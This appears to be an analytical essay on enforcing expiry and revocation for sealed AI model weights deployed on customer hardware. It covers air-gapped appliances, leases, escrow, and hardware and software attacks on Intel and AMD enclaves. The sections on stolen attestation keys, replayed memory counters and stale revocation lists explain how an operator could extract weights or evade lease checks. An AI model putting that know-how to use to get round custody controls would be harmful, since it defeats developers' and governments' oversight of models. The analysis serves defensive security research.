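Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced in April 2026 that it would sell access to Gemini on a single server that can run without an outside connection. The machine is a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns it. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) is based on an interview with Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, who described three ways in which the model leaves a machine:

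- Power. The model stays in volatile memory, and "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone."
- Tampering. A breach of the confidential-computing protections turns the machine off and leaves a marker. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.
- Replacement. To load a new version, the appliance connects briefly to Google over a private link. For a customer that allows no connection at all, Cirrascale unplugs and purges the server and delivers another.

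Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gives the same account of the memory and the response to intrusion.

None of these would stop an appliance that stayed switched on, offline and untouched. When Driggers said that it "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong", he was talking about tampering, not an expiry date. Neither Cirrascale's press release (2026) nor its product page mentions an expiry date or a remote stop.

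Google's documents don't establish what happens when Cirrascale's appliance goes offline, because it doesn't match either of the products they describe. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version on hardware that Google supplies and a connected version on the customer's own hardware. Cirrascale's machine resembles the connected version in its manufacturer, number of GPUs and type of ownership. But the connected version shuts down after half an hour without its heartbeat, while Cirrascale promises a fully air-gapped deployment.

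Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system built to stay disconnected permanently, but the system is a data-centre installation. Google also sells a small air-gapped appliance, which it describes as a cluster of three machines.

If Cirrascale's appliance uses the connected software unchanged, it stops about 30 minutes after someone unplugs the network. If Google has removed the heartbeat, there is no public evidence of a technical limit on how long the model can run while the power stays on.

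For the air-gapped version, the contract sets the limit. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require the customer to stop using the software and delete every copy when the subscription ends. The terms also allow Google to suspend a customer's use of its models after a security breach, but they don't describe a mechanism for doing so. The Gemini platform's foundation models are available only in deployments that Google operates, so Google's staff could presumably revoke a model by physically accessing the system and switching the model off.

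The claim that the model exists only in memory may also need qualifying. Google's specification for its connected server reserves six drives, about 92 terabytes in all, for data belonging to the virtual machines that run the model. Encrypted weights may well be stored on those drives, with only the key and the decrypted copy in memory. In that case, the machine would need a key from Google after a power failure, as in the lease protocol. If the drives hold no weights, a customer that allows no connection would need a new delivery of the weights after every power failure.

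Google could add an offline limit without new hardware. The parts list in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* for the connected server includes a TPM, which could hold a counter for a query quota. Google doesn't describe using it that way.

### Should the model fail closed?

Developers want the model to stop whenever permission can't be confirmed, as the Weight Custody Manifest requires, because otherwise a recipient could block a revocation by staying offline. Stopping can also protect the hospital's patients. If a developer discovers on day 12 that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the model should stop even if the hospital is offline.

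A government may also order a developer to cut off access to a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. It could do that because the weights were on servers it controlled. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest target for export controls, more so than access over the internet, so a developer that ships sealed copies abroad should expect similar orders.

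The same episode is the recipient's best evidence for the opposite view. A hospital outside the United States could lose its model in an afternoon because of a dispute between a foreign government and a foreign company. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026).

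The effect on sealed copies would have depended on the length of their leases. The restrictions lasted about 18 days. With a one-day lease, every foreign hospital would have lost the model for at least 17 of those days. With a 30-day lease renewed every 15 days, each hospital would have had between 15 and 30 days left on 12 June. About four in five would have kept the model throughout and the others would have lost it for at most three days, so the order would have had almost no effect on those copies.

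A lease term also works as a notice period. A hospital with 15 days left on its lease has 15 days to find a replacement, whatever happens to the developer. The hospital and developer can negotiate the term in advance, and the enclave will enforce it on both. A contractual promise of 15 days' notice is weaker because a government order could override it.

Continuity of care is the hospital's strongest reason to want a long term before the weights expire. Staff who have used the model for a year may be out of practice at the work it does, and if the network fails at night, there may be nobody available to phone for a code. A smaller fallback model would help here too. Some suppliers avoid the problem by restricting use. Google's air-gapped terms, for example, forbid customers to use its generative AI for clinical purposes but allow scheduling, other administrative tasks and non-clinical research.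 An outage would inconvenience a hospital that keeps to those terms but would not interrupt treatment.

In its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argued against proposals for hardware controls that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. It called such controls a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A model lease differs because the hospital agrees to it beforehand, the lease stops one program and leaves the GPU working, and the developer can replace the lease without making a new chip.

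One of NVIDIA's objections still applies: the developer's licence server is a single point of failure. An attacker who disabled the server could stop the model at every customer as their leases ran out, though longer leases would give the developer more time to repair it. NVIDIA's own instructions for sealed models include an emergency procedure for disabling key release, which stops new enclaves from obtaining a key but doesn't affect the chip.

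A developer's bankruptcy is a different problem, because the model could stop without anyone having decided to stop it. Software companies have long used escrow for this, with an independent agent holding the source code and giving it to the customer if the supplier fails. A hospital with sealed weights would only need someone to keep renewing its lease, so the agent wouldn't have to hold the code or the weights. The developer could put a second public key in the enclave program and give the matching signing key to the agent, which would use it only after a defined event such as a court's declaration of insolvency. The agent would also need a copy of the licence record so that it could stop renewing the lease when the hospital's paid term ended.

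That arrangement adds another party whose keys someone could steal. NVIDIA's statement cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip that relied on key escrow and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Escrowing a lease-signing key is less dangerous, because a thief could use it to extend licences but not to read patient records or weights. But the agent would also need the model key to restart a model after a power cut, and a thief with that key and the encrypted files would have the weights.

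Escrow offers less protection against a foreign government. An escrow agent in another country could keep renewing leases after the developer's government ordered renewals to stop. The hospital would want this, but the developer's government would have good reason to forbid it.

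## Does expiry hold against someone who attacks the hardware?

Code inside the enclave enforces every limit described so far, but only while the weights stay inside. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes an enclave as a way to separate the parties that run a chip, secure it and control the data. At the hospital, the operator runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the developer controls the weights. But the operator also owns the machine and can open its case at any time. If he gets the weights or the model key out once, he can run the model on another computer, where no date, quota or refused renewal applies.

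*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so users have to trust the place where the machine stands. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting large AI models on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, excludes these attacks too. A cloud customer can choose a provider with guarded buildings, but the developer of a sealed model can't make that choice.

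### What the published attacks achieved

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. All four exploit the memory encryption design that Intel and AMD chose for servers. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value under one key. The processor also doesn't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

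SGX on PCs protected against replayed memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and a large model needs that space. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes Intel's server design, which uses one spare bit per line of memory to record whether an enclave wrote it. That bit exposes a line that ordinary software has overwritten, but it can't expose a replayed old line that the enclave itself wrote, because the old line has the same mark.

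| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel server SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt or replay it | Intel: out of scope. AMD: security advisory |
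| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, and secret keys from programs inside enclaves | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Old memory accepted as current. On TDX, also memory contents and a forged launch measurement | Both had advance notice |

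SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, give the costs of the two older attacks. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and note that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

TEE.fail is the most damaging of the four for a key broker. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel certification key from a machine whose official status was "UpToDate", which let them sign attestations for programs that ran without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check using an attestation from a different computer, and they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

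The DDRop attack drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old contents. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used it on TDX to read another virtual machine's memory and then restore the original data, which left the victim's attestation unchanged. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they showed the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in the stronger optional mode, and it is enough for an operator to get the model key for a program he wrote himself.

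In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel says the attack "does not change Intel’s previous out of scope statement". In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so these attacks will work on current processors for as long as those processors are in use.

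Some attacks need no equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a hostile host interferes with the chip's start-up checks and can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported it in November, along with Skyfall, another attack that exposes data on SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root seed behind the attestation keys on AMD's Milan processors. Software attacks increase the number of possible attackers, because an intruder who took over the hospital's server remotely could try them without the hospital knowing.

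### Stolen keys and stale memory

A leaked attestation key lets the operator bypass the lease protocol without running the enclave. He signs a report that names the approved enclave program and contains a temporary public key of his own. The developer's server accepts the report because the signature is valid, the measurement is on the developer's list, and the chip identifier matches the licence, since the key came from the hospital's own chip. The server then encrypts the model key for the operator, whose program has no counter, clock or lease. Tying the attestation to the connection stops a relay attack but doesn't help here, because he holds the private keys for both. Pogorelec notes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest.

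Naming the chip in the licence still stops outsiders from using a key stolen from another chip. *TEE Anchor* points out that the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from. If the licence didn't name the chip, someone who extracted a key from a second-hand server in another country and knew the hospital's licence number could request the model.

Replayed memory can also roll back an enclave's query count while it runs. The designs in earlier sections assume that only a restart can erase the count. Suppose the developer grants a one-day lease with an allowance of 3,300 queries, and the enclave keeps the running total in memory. If the total has reached 3,000 and the processor reads back an old value of 500, the enclave will serve 2,500 more queries than the lease allows. The developer's server records only the allowance it granted, so it can't detect the extra queries.

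A deadline resists replay better than a usage count. Each renewal moves the deadline later, so an attacker who can only replay old memory would make the model stop sooner by restoring an old deadline. Restoring an old count would let the attacker exceed the quota, because the old count is lower than the true one. This is one reason to pair any count in memory with a short time limit.

A count held by a group of enclaves is also exposed if the operator owns the whole group. Narrator doesn't let a group resume once every member has restarted, but a machine with stale memory hasn't restarted, so that rule doesn't apply. A discrete TPM keeps its count outside the server's memory, but an attacker could put an interposer on the wires to it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) addresses this threat. Signed replies and a counter password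 should stop the interposer from forging a reading, as long as the enclave's own secrets are safe.

So far this is an inference from how DDRop works. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated attacks on TDX's page tables and control data, not on a counter kept by an application. An operator who could carry out those attacks on an Intel server would probably just read the weights. Replay is a greater worry where an attacker can disturb memory but not read it.

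### Revoking a chip

When a flaw has a fix, the chip maker can withdraw trust from machines that don't have it. Each attestation includes security version numbers, which rise when the maker fixes a flaw in the microcode or another trusted component. The maker publishes signed status data showing which numbers are current, and revocation lists of certificates whose keys should no longer be trusted. The developer's licence server checks each attestation against both before granting a lease.

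Intel (2021) explains that the version number in an SGX attestation reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started, because an enclave that ran under faulty microcode is only as secure as that microcode. The hospital can load a patch while the model is running, but its attestations won't show the patch until the operator has shut down every enclave. Some patches take full effect only after a reboot. Either way, the enclave has to restart and request the model key again.

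Attestation keys also change with these updates. AMD's chips derive each signing key from a secret seed and the version numbers, so a key stolen before a patch doesn't match the patched version. The attack on Milan removes that protection, because an attacker with the seed can calculate the key for a version the machine isn't running.

Interposers get around the whole system because they work on fully patched machines. The maker can only revoke the individual chip, and only after learning that its key has leaked. *TEE Anchor* warns that someone must first report the leak to the maker, which then needs time to act. After TEE.fail, Elod asked in a post on Intel's support forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, how long it takes before verifiers reject a leaked key. In the thread, which has no reply, he also worried that a previous owner of a second-hand processor could have extracted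 its key years before.

The developer can block a chip without waiting for Intel or AMD by keeping its own list of blocked chip identifiers on the licence server. A machine on that list fails its next renewal, even when hospital staff renew by phone, because the licence already names the chip.

### Old lists with valid signatures

Status data and revocation lists are themselves dated documents, with an issue date and a date by which the maker will replace them. Let *V* be the time between the two dates, and suppose the maker revokes a chip at time *R*. The last list without that revocation was signed no later than *R*, so a verifier with a correct clock stops relying on it by *R* + *V*. Many verifiers will also want to give customers a grace period *G* to install a patch. If that period starts when the verifier first sees the new status, then

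last acceptance ≤ *R* + *V* + *G*

With a 30-day list and a 14-day grace period, a machine with a known flaw can pass for up to 44 days, which is longer than the hospital's licence. The developer can cut this to about a day by downloading the list daily and allowing no grace period for serious flaws, but honest hospitals would then lose the model until they patched.

This bound relies on a good clock and a direct connection to the chip maker, and the developer's server has both. An enclave without a network may have neither, and it sometimes has to do the checking itself. For example, a CPU enclave may have to verify the GPU before it passes on the weights, or the members of a local group may have to verify one another. In these cases the host delivers the lists, so it can withhold the new one and supply an old one whose signature is still valid. If the host also sets the clock, it can keep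 the enclave from ever seeing the old list as expired.

A random number can't fix this the way it does for a lease, because the maker signs one list for everybody. With a true date at startup and a protected clock, the enclave can at least reject a list once *V* has passed, but then someone has to carry in a new list at that interval or the model stops. It would be better for the developer to put the current list's number in each signed lease grant and for the enclave to refuse any older list. The developer could also do all the checking on its own server before releasing the key, which avoids the problem at delivery but not for flaws discovered later.

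### What expiry still achieves after a break-in

Defenders of expiry accept that it can't recall stolen weights, but argue that short leases limit how many future versions a compromised machine receives and make each theft more expensive.

Suppose the developer releases a new version every three months and the hospital signs for two years, so it receives eight versions. An operator who breaks the enclave in the first month without being noticed gets all eight, whether the lease lasts an hour or a month, because his forged attestations renew as easily as real ones. If the developer finds out in the middle of the seventh month, the operator has three versions and gets no more. A separate key for each version, with a fresh check before each key is released, protects the other five. A shorter lease would only stop the genuine enclave sooner, and the operator no longer needs that enclave.

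Forged renewals are hard to detect because they look normal to the licence server. The developer would have to learn of them some other way, such as from an employee or a stolen copy that turns up online. The developer could act earlier by refusing every affected machine as soon as researchers publish an attack, but after DDRop that would leave almost no current Intel or AMD servers to ship the weights to.

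The claim about cost is weak for equipment, because De Meulemeester and colleagues published their board designs and firmware. The interposer can also stay in place after one short visit, so a second theft costs the operator very little. However, leases tie each theft to a real customer and a known chip, and once the developer discovers a theft, the thief needs another server and another contract. The risk of discovery would probably make a hospital hesitate, since it has a reputation to lose, but not a front company set up to steal the model.

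Expiry protects much better against attacks that come after the licence ends. Say the hospital's licence ran out on 30 March 2026, and its operator read about DDRop in September. He still has the encrypted weights on disk, but the enclave erased the model key in March and the developer's server won't release it again, even for a perfectly forged attestation. Messages he recorded in March don't help him either, because the temporary private key disappeared with the enclave's memory. Without an end date, the model might still have been running in September with its weights in memory.

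That benefit depends on where the key was stored. A server that enforces a quota with a local counter keeps the model key sealed on its disk so it can restart on its own, and the sealed file outlasts the licence. The counter stops the approved program at 1,000 batches, but it doesn't stop an attacker who later breaks the chip and opens the file. For a valuable model, this is a serious argument for keeping the key in memory and renewing it from the developer's server, despite the outages this causes.

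An enclave that the operator froze before its lease ended is an exception, since the weights are still in its encrypted memory. Fitting an interposer requires switching off the machine, which erases the weights. A software attack on a running machine would not require a shutdown.

The developer's other option is to keep the hardware out of the recipient's reach. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. If the hospital's server stood in a data centre run by a company with no use for the weights, the developer could demand such a statement from that company before every lease. The hospital would give up having the machine in its own building.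 De Meulemeester and colleagues list who could still reach it: technicians with access to the racks, anyone who handles the server in transit, and governments that can compel access.
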